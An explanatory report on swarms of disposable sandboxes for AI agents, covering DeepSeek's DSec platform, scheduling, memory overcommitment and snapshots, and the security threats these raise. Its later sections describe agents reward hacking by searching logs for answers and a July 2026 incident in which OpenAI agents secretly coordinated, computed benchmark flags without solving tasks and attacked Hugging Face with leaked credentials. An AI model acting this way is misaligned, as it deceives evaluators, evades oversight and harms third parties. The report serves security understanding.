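# Swarms of disposable sandboxes for autonomous AI agents: how they work and how secure they are

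## What is a swarm of disposable sandboxes?

A disposable sandbox is an isolated computing environment that a platform creates for one task or session and then deletes. Most of the code that runs in these sandboxes comes from AI agents. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. For example, an agent that repairs software lists files, edits them and runs tests, and it needs a computer to do so. Some developers run agents on their own machines, but a model can easily write a destructive command, and often no person reads the commands before they run. A sandbox gives the agent a separate computer whose loss would not matter to its owner. According to Anthropic, the company behind the coding agent Claude Code, isolation limits what a session can read, write and contact over the network, which matters most when the agent runs unattended.

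A swarm is many such agents running at the same time in separate sandboxes. It helps to start with a single sandbox, because a swarm creates and discards thousands of them.

### One task from start to finish

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in Sphinx, an open-source program that generates documentation. First, the harness or a larger training system that starts the harness has to request a sandbox. The harness is the program that runs the agent's loop by calling the model, carrying out its tool calls and returning the results. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains and tests its models, and includes a sample request for a Sphinx sandbox. The request names an image, the set of stored files from which a new sandbox starts. It limits the sandbox to four processor cores and about 4 GB of memory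 and sets an idle timeout of 300, presumably seconds. It lets the sandbox download packages from PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, but not from NPM, the equivalent for JavaScript. The initial user is "root", the account with full administrative rights inside the sandbox. The sandbox is meant to prevent those rights from giving the agent any power outside it.

The caller also has to choose a type of sandbox. A container is an isolated group of processes that shares a kernel with the other containers on the machine. The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, files, processes and devices. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. It provides a stronger barrier than a container, but it uses more memory and starts more slowly. DeepSeek runs most software-engineering tasks, including the Sphinx bug, in containers and offers microVMs for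 security-sensitive ones. It offers full virtual machines for work that needs a complete commercial operating system such as Android.

The platform then picks a host, one of the machines that run sandboxes, and sets up the environment there. DSec does this by stacking separately stored layers: a base image with the operating system and programming language, a workspace with the Sphinx code and its dependencies, and any toolkits the agent needs, such as the harness.

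The agent then works in a loop. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a minimal version with three tools: one runs any terminal command, one views and edits files, and one declares the task finished. At each turn the model writes a tool call, the sandbox executes it, and the output is added to the history that the model reads before writing the next call. The loop stops when the model calls the finishing tool or reaches a maximum number of turns. To fix the Sphinx bug, the agent might search the source for the function mentioned in the bug report, write a short script that reproduces the error, change a few lines, run the tests, read the failure, and change the lines again. The sandbox keeps its state throughout the run, so a package that the agent installs at turn 5 is still there at turn 50, and a file that it deletes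 by mistake stays deleted.

The model runs outside the sandbox. According to *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026), commercial platforms usually put the harness, the working files and the tool processes in one microVM, while the model runs in a separate service that the harness calls. The sandbox therefore confines what the model's commands do, and deleting it does not affect the model.

When the agent says it has finished, its work has to be checked. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on the model of that name, describes coding tasks that include two kinds of check. Some fail on the original code and must pass after the repair. Others already pass and must continue to pass, so that an agent cannot fix the bug by breaking something else. Anything worth keeping has to leave the sandbox around this point, either as a file that the harness copies out or as changes that the agent sends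 to a code repository, because the sandbox is deleted next. This happens when the caller stops it or when its allotted time runs out and the platform reclaims it. In a sample of 30,000 containers and 10,000 microVMs on DSec, Huang and colleagues found median lifetimes of 17.4 and 15.5 minutes respectively, though the longest-lived 1% of each lasted more than three hours.

Some disposable sandboxes are saved or reused after a task. A platform can take a snapshot, a saved copy of a sandbox's disk and sometimes its memory, and later start the same sandbox or copies of it from there. DeepSeek's agents use disk snapshots to turn a working session into a reusable environment. Memory snapshots are used when a training job loses its graphics processors to other work. The training system sends DSec a request to pause the job's sandboxes, and DSec saves the memory and execution state of each microVM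 so that it can resume later. DSec is also designed to reuse containers for short jobs that need no memory of earlier steps, such as compiling a program, and it cleans up after each job on a best-effort basis.

### What people use them for

DeepSeek built its platform for reinforcement learning and evaluation. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. One complete attempt is called a rollout. An evaluation works in much the same way, except that the scores are used only to measure the model. Both need many clean sandboxes. If a sandbox still held files from an earlier attempt, the agent could copy the answer and the score would be meaningless. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes each task as a package containing a problem, an environment and a verification system. DeepSeek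 therefore tries to remove any trace of the solution before it stores the environment. Training the V4.1 generation raised the company's demand to millions of sandboxes at once.

Hosted agents are products built on the same machinery. In a cloud session of Claude Code, Anthropic's service copies the customer's code from GitHub into an isolated virtual machine. The agent changes the code there and pushes the changes back as a branch, a separate line of changes, for the customer to review. The customer can close their laptop while the agent works. After a period of inactivity, the service reclaims the virtual machine. A customer who reopens the session gets a new machine with the conversation restored, but Anthropic warns that commands still running when the old one was reclaimed are lost. The French company Mistral runs its Vibe Code Web agent in a similar way. On its *Sandbox environment*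 page, it promises one sandbox per session, no data shared with other users, and deletion when the session ends. Wu and colleagues list OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Tencent among the other providers of hosted agents or platforms for them. They write that part of the attraction is that a user can start many tasks together and let each run for hours.

An agent can also divide one job among many agents. In Claude Code's Projects feature, the customer holds a single conversation while Claude starts parallel cloud sessions, tracks them and reports back. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, advertises larger groups. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, reports that Kimi K2.5 could direct up to 100 sub-agents and K2.6 up to 300, but it takes the K2.6 figure from Moonshot's product material and does not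 treat it as a reproducible result.

The number of agents can differ from the number of sandboxes. A Claude Code session can create subagents to take over part of the work, each with its own context window (the text available to the model). These subagents belong to the session that created them and stop when the platform reclaims that session's virtual machine. A Project instead spreads its work over several cloud sessions. The difference matters a lot for security because agents in the same sandbox share its files, while agents in separate sandboxes can affect each other only through an outside channel.

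### Parallel agents and cooperating agents

The phrase in this report's title goes back to an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described many thousands of actions "across a swarm of short-lived sandboxes". Hugging Face did not yet know which model had carried them out. The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models, mainly an unreleased research model, that OpenAI had been testing in internal cybersecurity evaluations.

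The term "swarm" doesn't specify whether the agents work together. A customer who starts five Claude Code tasks from a terminal gets five sessions that run independently. A Project might also use five virtual machines, but one agent hands out the work and collects the results. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well language models coordinate other agents, uses "agent swarm" only when a single orchestrator creates subagents during the run, gives them different roles and tools, lets them work in parallel and combines their results. That definition excludes independent runs, such as ten thousand separate attempts at ten thousand training tasks.

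Some cases fall in between. When DeepSeek prepares a coding task for training, one agent designs the task, another builds the environment, several more try to solve it, and an inspecting agent reads their attempts and looks for faults. They all contribute to one product, but the solving agents gain nothing from one another. They should not see each other's work, because the inspecting agent would then learn little about how hard the task is.

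For judging security, it is more useful to define a swarm more loosely, as many agents running at once in separate sandboxes, whether or not anyone wants them to cooperate. Designers may intend the agents to be independent, but the platform has to enforce it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents should stay isolated from one another in most of the company's training and evaluation settings, and that OpenAI enables delegation and communication features only in some. In the July incident, agents that should have worked alone found ways to exchange messages anyway, and a security plan that covered only official teams of agents would have missed them.

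### Four threats

Sandboxes have to cope with several kinds of trouble, and a defence that stops one may do nothing about another.

*Hostile content* can mislead the agent. Agents read many things their users did not write, such as web pages, bug reports and code comments, and an instruction planted in that text may change what the agent does next. Security researchers call this prompt injection. For example, when Claude Code's auto-fix feature is on, the agent reads new review comments on a proposed code change and pushes a fix when it judges the request clear. Anthropic warns that the agent's own replies can trigger other automation in repositories where a comment is enough to deploy infrastructure. Misleading text may also come from within a swarm. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. Strong isolation limits the damage but cannot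 prevent all of it, because a misled agent may need only the access its owner gave it to cause harm.

An *agent exceeding its task* can cause harm without an outsider's involvement. During training, agents sometimes find unintended ways to score well, which researchers call reward hacking. Huang and colleagues report that agents on DSec looked through the platform's logs for leftover answers. They also report damage from mistakes. One agent ran a text search over every file in the file system and reached a special file that exposes kernel data, triggering a bug that crashed the kernel. Knowing an agent's intentions therefore does little to help the operator decide how much protection the machine needs.

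*One customer attacking another* is an old problem in cloud computing. A host serves many customers, and code that breaks out of one customer's sandbox may reach another's files and passwords. Wu and colleagues therefore argue that a container with a shared kernel is too weak a boundary between customers, and that each agent should have its own kernel. On a private platform such as DeepSeek's, the users all work for the same company, so the usual worry is a milder one, that one experiment will use up the memory another needs. DeepSeek divides its machines into separate groups partly to prevent this.

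Finally, an *outsider can use sandboxes to attack someone else*. The attacker may rent them like any other customer or take over ones that somebody has left exposed, and the victim may have no dealings with the platform. Even a sandbox that nothing escapes from can be used this way, because the attack goes out through network access that the platform allows. According to OpenAI, one of its agents gained control of a sandbox in an application that a customer ran on the cloud platform Modal, and kept it as a base for later attacks. The same event can be classified differently depending on whose machines are considered. The July incident was a case of agents exceeding their task for OpenAI, but an outside attack for Hugging Face, which did not own the sandboxes and could not shut them down.

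## How does a platform run hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once?

The Sphinx repair needs one sandbox for perhaps a quarter of an hour. On a typical day, a single unit of DeepSeek's platform, DSec, supplies about 3 million sandboxes. A unit is a group of about 160 machines with a total of 30,000 processor cores and 250 terabytes (TB) of memory. DeepSeek runs several units, which all read their images from the same storage system. Huang and colleagues report that one unit has had about 380,000 sandboxes alive at once and has created more than 5,000 in one second.

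### Demand comes in bursts

Three million sandboxes a day is about 35 starts a second. Multiplying that rate by the average lifetime gives the average number running at once. Using the median container lifetime of 17.4 minutes (1,044 seconds) in place of the average gives about 36,000, less than a tenth of the peak.

This estimate is too low, because a few sandboxes that run for hours raise the mean lifetime well above the median. But for 380,000 to be the ordinary level, the mean would have to be about three hours, and DeepSeek reports that lifetime only for the longest-lived sandboxes in its sample. Most of the gap between the estimate and 380,000 must therefore come from bursts. The creation rate is also evidence of bursts, regardless of lifetimes, since 5,000 a second is more than 140 times the daily average.

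The bursts occur because the training system works through its tasks in batches. A typical container job creates thousands of sandboxes within a short window, and the largest jobs request up to 32,000. At 5,000 a second, DSec can create 32,000 sandboxes in six or seven seconds. At the average rate, this would take a quarter of an hour, and expensive graphics processors might sit idle in the meantime.

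### From request to running sandbox

A platform's control plane is the set of services that create, place, configure and delete sandboxes. On DSec, requests come from training and evaluation programs on DeepSeek's GPU servers. DeepSeek keeps those servers on a separate network from the machines that run untrusted code, and the only route between them is a gateway that carries every request and command.

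An identity service first checks who is calling, whether the caller may create sandboxes, and whether the request fits within the caller's quota. A quota can be subdivided. For example, a researcher with a quota of 10,000 sandboxes could give an agent a sub-project with a quota of 500. The agent could divide those further, but it could never hand out more capacity or permissions than it had received. DeepSeek applies the same rules to people and agents.

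Next, the placement engine chooses a machine. It discards machines that are unhealthy or lack the right hardware. Sending each request to the least busy remaining machine would overload that machine in a burst. The engine relies on load figures that a monitoring service collects at intervals, so thousands of requests arriving together would all go to whichever machine was least busy when the figures were last collected.

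DSec instead picks a few suitable machines at random for each request and uses the least loaded one. Huang and colleagues don't say how many it picks, but suppose it is three. The emptiest of 160 machines would then be picked for about 3 in every 160 requests, so it would get about 94 sandboxes from a burst of 5,000 requests instead of all 5,000. A request would go to one of the busiest tenth of machines only if all three machines picked were in that tenth, which happens for about one request in a thousand. Each copy of the placement engine also adds its own latest placements to the load figures, which makes them a little less stale.

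The chosen machine then checks its own capacity, because the placement engine's figures may be wrong. If the machine is short of memory or processor time, it rejects the sandbox and the placement engine tries another machine. Otherwise, a program on the machine prepares the storage, applies the network rules and starts the sandbox. Inside the sandbox, a small proxy named aether receives each command and passes it to chronus, a program that runs one shell session. Several sessions can run at once, so an agent can leave a server running in one and test it from another.

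The sandbox's identifier contains the name of the machine that holds it, so any copy of the gateway can forward a command without looking up the sandbox's location, and DeepSeek can add more copies when traffic grows. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a service that spreads training sandboxes over several locations and cloud providers. The reply to each creation request names the cluster that holds the new sandbox, and later commands go directly to that cluster.

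When a unit is more than 80% full, DSec sends some new sandboxes to rented cloud machines, but only if the files for their tasks are already in the cloud. DeepSeek found that 30 TB of image files, with duplicates removed, was enough for 70% of container tasks, so it copies those files there ahead of time and runs the other tasks on its own machines. In one unit, 200 cloud machines handle about 30% of the peak overflow.

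### Assembling the files

The simplest way to give a sandbox its files is to pack them into one image and copy it to the machine, but DeepSeek has too many images for that. During one week in early 2026, its containers used 11,266 base images and 102,171 task-specific workspaces, and its microVMs used another 53,590 workspaces. Together they took up more than 130 TB, while each machine in DeepSeek's test cluster has between 3.4 and 5.8 TB of local disk. Keeping popular images on every machine would help little because few are popular. Within one job, the median container image serves three sandboxes and the median microVM image serves one.

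DSec stores its layers separately so that many sandboxes can share them. Linux can merge several read-only directories into what looks like a single directory tree, with a writable layer on top. When the agent edits a Sphinx source file, the changed copy goes into that sandbox's writable layer and hides the original underneath. Other sandboxes on the same machine still read the original.

Layers also reduce the work of updating toolkits. DeepSeek used 103 toolkits that week, including its own agent harness. If every image fused a workspace with its toolkits, a new version of the harness could force DeepSeek to rebuild an image for every workspace that used it. The work of updating *k* toolkits across *N* workspaces would grow with *k* × *N*. With separate layers, it grows only with *k*, because DeepSeek rebuilds each changed toolkit once and combines it with the existing workspaces.

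An older alternative is to ship the workspace as a compressed archive, and each sandbox must unpack its own copy before the agent can do anything. DeepSeek compared this with its layers on the same workspaces and toolkits, replaying the same recorded tool calls instead of running a live model so that only the file delivery differed. Tasks finished in 45 minutes with layers and 79 minutes with archives, and the archives caused about 5.5 times as much writing to disk.

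Even a layered image would take a long time to download in full, and most of the data would go unread. The Python images that DeepSeek sampled hold 6.0 GB, of which running sandboxes read 6.0%, or about 360 MB. Across five programming languages, the share ranged from 4.2% to 13.3%. DSec therefore starts a container before its files have arrived. The machine keeps a local index of file names and locations and fetches the contents from shared storage when a program first reads them. The storage system handles large reads well but small, scattered ones badly, so the machine fetches data in large blocks and keeps whatever the agent writes on its own disk.

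To measure the gain, DeepSeek launched 8,192 containers on 10 machines as part of a real evaluation job whose images ran to several gigabytes each. It compared three ways of supplying the images:

| Method | Time to finish all tasks | Data written to disk per machine |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch files when a program reads them | about 35 minutes | about 700 GB |
| Download each full image first | over 60 minutes | over 1,600 GB |
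| Images already on the machine | about 35 minutes | about 600 GB |

Fetching image data on demand did about as well as having every image in place beforehand. With full downloads, container creation lagged for the first 20 minutes. The test used DeepSeek's own workload and storage system, so a company with slower shared storage might see a smaller gain.

Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid large images in *SWE-MiniSandbox* by giving each task a private directory and a small Python environment instead of a container. In their training runs, preparing an environment took about 24 seconds, compared with about 90 with containers. Storage fell from 295 GB to 13.5 GB for a collection of 50,000 tasks, and from 605 GB to 89 GB for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug repairs. The disk still became the bottleneck when too many tasks decompressed their files at once, so they limit how many can do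 so. The method suits ordinary Python projects, but they recommend containers for tasks with strict system requirements.

Cheng and colleagues go further and start every task from the same 1.1 GB image, letting the agent install whatever else it needs. Running 512 sandboxes used about 100 GB of memory, or 5% of one large server's total. This works well for general tasks, but the agent needs somewhere to download packages from and spends part of its run setting up.

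### Promising more than the machines have

If none of the sandboxes had gone to the cloud, each of the 160 machines would have held nearly 2,400 of them at the peak of 380,000. If every sandbox had requested four cores and about 4 GB of memory, as the Sphinx sandbox did, they would have needed about 1.5 million cores and 1,500 TB of memory in total. That is roughly 50 times the cores and six times the memory that the unit has.

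A platform can promise its sandboxes more than the hardware can deliver at once, which is called overcommitment. This works because an agent's sandbox spends most of its time waiting for the model to write the next command. About 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes use an average of no more than 5% of the processor capacity they requested. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern from another production cluster, where processors were idle more than 80% of the time. DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on a single machine without trouble.

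Many platforms give each sandbox a request, which the scheduler counts when it decides whether another sandbox fits, and a limit, which is the most the sandbox may use. In *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a system for training coding agents, each sandbox requests a quarter of a core but may use up to four. A server with 176 cores to allocate can run 252 sandboxes, whose requests add up to 63 cores and whose limits add up to 1,008. With more than 200 attempts running, the sandboxes and supporting services peaked at about 50 cores. This works only if agents are busy at different times. If they all began compiling at once, they would compete for the same cores even if the platform refused new sandboxes.

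Memory is harder to share than processor time. When one sandbox goes idle, another can use its processor core a moment later, but the idle sandbox's memory may hold a running server or a half-finished test that the agent will need again.

MicroVMs also waste memory in ways that containers mostly avoid. When a program in a microVM reads a file, the host and the microVM's own kernel each keep a copy in memory to speed up later reads. With 500 microVMs reading the same base image, the machine could hold 501 copies of the same data. DSec removes this duplication by letting the microVMs read the host's copy directly. However, each microVM must then set aside memory to keep track of the shared disk, 2 GB for a 128 GB disk. DeepSeek therefore uses this method for the read-only layers and treats large writable disks differently.

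For those disks, DSec tries to recover memory that a microVM no longer needs. A monitor inside each microVM drops file data from memory when no program has used it for a while. The microVM then reports its free memory to the host, which can give that memory to another sandbox.

DeepSeek tested the two methods separately and together on a real training workload, against an unmodified setup. Sharing file data cut peak memory use by 40.2%. Recovering idle memory barely changed the peak but reduced memory use over the whole run by 21.2%. Using both gave the lowest overall memory use. Sharing also raised peak processor use from 26.5% to 41.4%, partly because a microVM may have to wait the first time it touches a shared file. An operator short of processors might recover idle memory but leave sharing off.

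The host manages memory most efficiently in 2 MB blocks, and by default a microVM reports only blocks that are entirely free. But the microVM's kernel mixes the harness's data with the data of short-lived tools, so when a compiler exits, the memory it used may go unreported because the harness still occupies part of the same blocks. *Tide*, by Wu and colleagues, addresses this by giving each tool its own blocks and returning all of them to the host when the tool exits. It can also move the harness's memory to disk during a long wait for the model.

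On six tasks with three harnesses, Tide used 34% to 45% less memory over the run than a setup with free-memory reports alone, and the harness took 1% to 5% longer. These figures come from one recorded run for each task and harness. The comparison also didn't include DeepSeek's monitor for untouched file data, so Tide might save less on DSec.

A machine that allots its sandboxes more memory than it has can run out unless something controls their growth. *TenonAgent* (2026) removes idle sandboxes from memory between an agent's steps and slows down active ones when their memory use grows too fast. With an 8 GB memory budget, the full system had no out-of-memory failures. With the growth control switched off, the same workload had three and took 44% longer.

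### When a crowded machine changes the answer

Overcommitment can slow an agent down even when nothing crashes. DeepSeek measured this with a chess-playing agent that has a time limit for each move. When other work used half of the machine's capacity, each step took 45.2% longer. Giving the other work a lower priority improved this by at most 3.4%, because modern processor cores run two threads at once and a low-priority program on one thread still slows the program on the other. DSec therefore also keeps unrelated low-priority work off the second thread of a core that is running an urgent task. This cut the slowdown to 17.3%, which DeepSeek considers tolerable.

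Sharing processors between sandboxes might be a problem for some agents. An agent that is trying to make a program faster will time each version and keep the best. If another sandbox takes the processor during a timing, the agent may throw away an improvement. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *TideSand*, using one server with 56 cores available for sandboxes. They recorded agents at work and replayed the recordings under different sharing policies. With AlgoTune, a benchmark in which agents speed up algorithms, they scored identical final solutions under each policy. Simple overcommitment changed the scores by an average of +77%, with a standard deviation of 278%. When they reserved the full resources and ran the test a second time, the scores changed by only 1%.

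TideSand delays a tool call until the machine has room for it. The model's reply passes through a proxy, which can hold back a command for a few seconds. To the agent, this delay looks the same as a slow model, and the command runs at full speed once it starts. TideSand estimates how much processor time the next command will need from the highest use during the sandbox's last three heavy commands. If the estimate is at least half the sandbox's limit, TideSand reserves the whole limit. It releases the command when current use, the expected use of commands it has just released, and the new reservation add up to no more than 70% of the machine's cores.

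With this policy, AlgoTune scores fell by an average of 4%, and across all the tests the server completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as with full reservations. Li and colleagues compare their simple overcommitment policy to DSec's, but their policy lacked the thread controls that helped the chess agent. The 77% is not an estimate of the error on DeepSeek's platform.

These savings matter more as models get cheaper. Li and colleagues measured the cost of running agents on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. The sandbox accounted for 16.4% of the combined model and sandbox cost with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and 74.2% with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. Commercial providers overcommit in their own ways. According to Li and colleagues, E2B assigns physical memory only when a sandbox uses it, and Modal guarantees each sandbox some processor time but lets it use more when the machine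 has spare capacity.

### Pausing and stopping

Before V4.1, DeepSeek ran the harness inside the training job. When the job lost its graphics processors to other work, the harness stopped, and its sandbox kept running without receiving commands. To recover, the training system replayed a log of earlier commands, using the logged results instead of running the commands again. DeepSeek has since moved the harness into a sandbox, with a separate container to manage the run. The agent's progress now stays on DSec, and the training job reconnects when it gets its processors back.

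Meanwhile, DSec pauses the job's sandboxes to free their memory. It shuts down a microVM after saving its memory to a snapshot, and it freezes a container's processes and moves their memory to disk. The next command automatically resumes either kind. DeepSeek hasn't published measurements of how long resuming takes, because its tests left out the links between DSec and training.

It is hard to choose a time limit for a sandbox because an agent waiting for a slow model looks much like an abandoned one. The engineering blog tianpan.co recommends checking for several signs of abandonment together, such as no connected client, no model call in progress and no recent file changes, and suspending a sandbox before deleting it. A mistake then causes a short delay instead of the loss of hours of work.

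Stopping sandboxes can overload a platform. *Sandman* (2026) describes a training service whose developers first rented sandboxes from a managed Amazon service. By default, the Amazon service allowed 30 calls a second for starting, stopping or using sessions, and 1,000 sessions at a time. The developers negotiated higher limits for starting and using sessions. When two kinds of training job later began replacing their sandboxes at the same time, requests to stop the old ones reached about 117 a second, including retries, and agents' runs timed out. The developers then moved the sandboxes onto their own cluster, where deleting the training program's container also removes any sandboxes it has left behind.

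### Having a sandbox ready before anyone asks

DSec builds most sandboxes after a request arrives and tries to make that fast. Another approach is to build them early and keep them waiting in a "warm pool". Google's GKE Agent Sandbox does this on Kubernetes, an open-source system for running containers across many machines. According to Google Cloud's documentation, the customer writes a template for the sandbox and chooses how many copies to keep ready. When an agent needs a sandbox, it submits a claim and a controller assigns it a waiting copy, so the agent doesn't have to wait for an image to download.

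In *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone*, Royal and Hockin (2026) state that one cluster can assign 300 sandboxes a second, with 90% of them ready within 200 milliseconds. These are Google's own figures, and the announcement doesn't describe the machines or the workload behind them. They measure how fast the system can assign sandboxes that already exist, whereas DSec's 5,000 a second is a rate of creating new ones.

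A warm pool has to refill as quickly as it empties. If a new sandbox takes four seconds to prepare and customers claim 300 a second, about 1,200 must be in preparation at any time. The reserve must be larger if preparation takes longer or demand suddenly rises. Idle sandboxes also occupy memory, so Google keeps a second reserve of suspended virtual machines, which can refill the pool and cost less than running ones.

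Pools work best when many customers want the same environment. According to tianpan.co, starting a bare microVM takes a fraction of a second, while installing a project's dependencies can take 40 seconds or more, so a pool of generic machines removes little of the wait. DeepSeek has over 150,000 workspaces and uses most of them only a few times. Huang and colleagues argue that preparing images early would only make the copying happen sooner. DSec's exception is its reusable containers for short jobs, where one environment can serve many callers.

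A snapshot lets a platform skip some of the setup without keeping a machine running. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers this in Lambda MicroVMs, which it introduced in June 2026. AWS (2026) describes launch and resume as "near-instant" without giving a figure. The customer supplies instructions for building the environment. AWS follows them once, starts the application and saves a snapshot after the application has loaded. Every new microVM starts from that snapshot. When a microVM is idle, AWS can suspend it with its memory and disk intact and resume it when traffic returns.

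Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a separate AWS service for running agents, gives each user session its own microVM. It ends a session after 15 minutes without activity or after eight hours in total, and a later request under the same session name gets a new environment. Customers can set the idle limit anywhere from one minute to eight hours, according to AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings*.

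Snapshots are also useful in training, because reinforcement learning often needs many attempts at one task from the same starting point. Researchers may also want to branch from the middle of an attempt to see whether a different next step would have worked better. *DeltaBox* (2026) keeps a frozen copy of a sandbox in memory and creates new sandboxes from it in milliseconds. The new sandboxes share the frozen copy's memory, and each gets its own version of a piece of data only when it changes that data. DeltaBox takes snapshots while the agent is waiting for the model, which hides most of the delay. If the frozen copy is no longer in memory, DeltaBox has to restore the sandbox by a slower method.

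A platform can also predict which sandbox an agent will need next and start it early. Zhang, Wo and colleagues (2026) timed 32 tool environments and found that most took two to four seconds to start, while the heaviest took about 20. Their system, *SpecBox*, reads the model's output as it is generated and starts a sandbox when the text suggests a particular tool. It also learns which tools tend to follow one another. For example, an agent that searches for a paper will often open a document reader next. Guessing too early wastes memory on sandboxes that no agent uses, but guessing late saves little time. In tests with many simultaneous agents, SpecBox cut the response time of the slowest 1% of requests by a factor of up to 2.9 compared with starting each sandbox on demand. Its peak memory use was 45.9% lower than with every sandbox running all the time.

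## Why do swarms work at machine speed?

Predicting which sandbox an agent will need next saves a few seconds each time. The way agents use their sandboxes saves far more time, and even a single agent gets part of that saving.

### Working without pauses

Suppose an agent takes ten minutes to attempt a task, running 40 commands that take 15 seconds each. If a person had to approve each command and took 30 seconds to notice and read the request, the attempt would take half an hour. With 1,000 agents, there would be 40,000 commands to approve, and a person who spent five seconds on each would need more than 55 hours. Developers therefore often let agents in sandboxes run commands without approval.

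Swarms also work quickly because each agent's steps are short. When a command fails, the agent reads the error message within seconds and tries something else. A human programmer does the same more slowly, and stops for meals and sleep.

People still decide a lot before the agent starts. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that nobody approved each action in OpenAI's July tests, but people had chosen the goal, the tools, the computing power and the permissions. Review can also be faster than having a person read every command. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an optional mode in which a second model checks commands that need extra permissions. It blocks risky commands or asks the user about them, so the user has far fewer to read.

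### A thousand attempts at once

One thousand ten-minute attempts take just under seven days if they run one after another, and ten minutes if they run at the same time in 1,000 sandboxes. The total amount of computing is the same. If one success is enough, the parallel run may use more, because an agent working in sequence can stop when it succeeds, while a swarm has already started every attempt.

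Parallel attempts also make rare successes likely. Let *p* be the probability that one attempt succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the results of the others, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a model has a success probability of *p* = 0.001 per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 63% for *n* = 1,000 attempts and 95% for 3,000. Such a model can therefore be a fairly reliable way to get one success, provided that someone can pay for the attempts. The sandboxes are no obstacle, since DeepSeek's platform can create 1,000 of them in a fifth of a second.

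Failures are easy to recover from because the sandboxes are disposable. If an agent deletes a system file, it loses its current attempt, and the platform starts a new sandbox from the same image. A person with one computer would have to repair it before trying again, or work carefully enough to avoid breaking it. But some failures affect other sandboxes, such as when a command in a container crashes the shared kernel and takes down every other container on that machine.

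Someone or something also has to recognise a successful attempt. Automated tests do this for the Sphinx repair. Hacking benchmarks often use a "flag", a piece of data that the agent must retrieve to prove that it broke into the target. Without a quick check like these, a person would have to read all 1,000 attempts at an essay to judge them.

The ten-minute figure assumes that all attempts take equally long. An operator who needs only one success can stop the other attempts once one succeeds, but a training job may need the whole batch to finish. About one in a hundred of DeepSeek's sampled containers lasted more than three hours, so about ten in a batch of 1,000 similar containers would last that long.

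### Copies of one model fail together

The independence assumption is usually wrong because the agents in a swarm tend to be copies of the same model. If that model doesn't know a technique, most of the copies will miss it.

The table compares two hypothetical collections of problems by the share that at least one attempt solves. In both, a single attempt succeeds one time in 1,000 on average. In the uniform collection, every problem has that success rate. In the mixed collection, the model can never solve half of the problems, and it solves each of the others two times in 1,000.

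| Attempts per problem | Uniform collection | Mixed collection |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 43% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

The results are nearly the same at 100 attempts, so a small trial wouldn't reveal the blind spot. By 10,000 attempts, the swarm has solved almost everything in the mixed collection that it ever will, so more copies would add little.

OpenAI found a similar limit with ExploitGym, the benchmark in its July tests, which asks agents to exploit software vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, despite many attempts. Some of these may be impossible because not every vulnerability can be exploited, so the models' blind spots may not explain every failure. Either way, running more agents to make the same kind of attempt would be unlikely to raise the share of solved tasks above 78%.

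Agents fail in less similar ways when they run on different models or receive different instructions and hints. They may also change their approach on their own when repeated attempts stop working. In ExploitGym, agents increasingly looked for ways around the task. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board they improvised in July.

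### Starting from another agent's discovery

Communication can help a swarm much more than extra copies can. Suppose a task requires three discoveries in a row, and an attempt has a 1% chance of making each one. An isolated agent has to make all three in the same attempt, which has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, so even 3,000 isolated attempts would have only a 0.3% chance of producing a success.

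If the agents share what they find, a first round of 1,000 attempts will almost certainly make the first discovery. Agents in the next round start from that discovery and need only the second, and a third round finishes the task. The total is again 3,000 attempts, but the chance of success is now above 99.9%, and three ten-minute rounds take half an hour. In practice the gain will be smaller, because agents have to find, understand and trust one another's results.

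The July incident is the best-documented case of this. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The agents found one another through Artifactory, the software OpenAI used as its package mirror. A package mirror is an internal server that fetches and stores software packages so that sandboxes need not contact the internet. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face.

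Within an hour of the first message, one agent suggested a way to calculate the flags that ExploitGym would accept. Another agent later extracted the real flag from its own target and confirmed that the calculation worked. From then on, any agent that read the board could produce a flag without solving its task.

The attack on Hugging Face grew in a similar way. OpenAI reports that one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, checked that they worked and posted them for the others. Another built a dataset that made a Hugging Face server return its local files. Agents in separate tests reproduced the method and posted a production credential they had recovered. Another agent used that credential to reach cloud storage credentials. One agent also worked out how to make a server run a command but stopped before doing so, and a later agent ran the command.

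Because the agents shared what they learned, one agent's failure could still help the others. Many agents believed they had spoiled their own chances by seeing a flag too early, and called themselves "poisoned". Some volunteered for experiments that might make them fail their own task but would give the others useful information. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents reached milestones this way that none could have reached alone.

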